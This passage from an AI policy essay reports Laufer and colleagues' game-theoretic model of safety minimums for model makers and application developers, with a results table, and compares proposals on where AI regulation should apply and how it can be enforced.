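The maker does nothing because it earns more that way. The regulated product is then slightly less safe than the unregulated one. The table gives this result and three others from the same formulas.

| Minimum for maker | Minimum for specialist | Maker's level | Final safety | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
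| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, there is a weak minimum that lowers safety when it applies only to the specialist. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot lower safety.

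With minimums of 0.5 and 1, both companies earn more than without regulation. They could not rely on a private promise to reach those levels, because the specialist would gain by doing less once the maker had done its part. The law makes the promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

A strict rule for the specialist alone also produces a safety level of 1 (third row), which complicates the case for regulating both. But the maker then takes all the profit, so a real specialist might well leave the market. In this game, a rule's strictness matters for safety at least as much as its target.

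The game's assumptions limit how well its results apply to real laws. Safety in the game is a single quantity, so the specialist can replace whatever the maker leaves out, which is not true of clean training data. The game also assumes that the specialist knows exactly how safe the model is and that customers pay more for safer products. It has only one maker, whereas a real specialist could switch to another if its maker became careless. Laufer and colleagues found the same effect in simulated games that included performance, but they did not test it on real companies.

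The result is still a useful warning for the EU, where security duties will apply to developers of high-risk applications but not to makers of ordinary models. If officials interpret those duties leniently, model makers may leave more of the security work to application developers who are less able to do it.

### Proposals that combine levels

Several of these writers would combine levels, though they do it in different ways.

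| Proposal | What triggers the duties | What the duties cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid | Training one model above a compute or cost threshold | All of the developer's risky activities |
| Laufer and colleagues | Making a model or adapting one | A minimum safety level for each company |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Hosting a model, open or closed | Monitoring and reporting misuse |
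| Curl and Rozenshtein's framework | Depends on the harm | Whatever the best-placed party can prevent |

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider their hybrid a sensible step towards a rule based fully on the company. SB 53 already resembles the hybrid, since a model triggers the law but its duties extend to what a large developer does internally.

Curl and Rozenshtein suggest asking how much an official would need to know about the circumstances to recognise a harm, but they do not recommend a particular law. Child sexual abuse material is harmful in any setting, so a rule against it can apply early, and the law could hold every company in the chain liable for it. Whether a fabricated video is satire or deception depends on how people share it, so a rule about such videos should apply later.

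Curl and Rozenshtein also borrow the principle from accident law that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. This principle does not always settle who is responsible. If a chatbot gives false medical advice, the maker could have trained it to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, and the user could have checked with a doctor. Curl and Rozenshtein accept that reasonable people will disagree about which of these was cheapest.

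Rules on models are easier to enforce than rules on use because fewer companies make models than use them. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the likelihood of getting caught deters people far more than the size of the penalty. A small office can watch a handful of model makers closely, but it cannot watch every hospital that connects an assistant to its email. Rules on use therefore work best where inspectors already visit, as they do in health care and banking, and can add AI to what they check.
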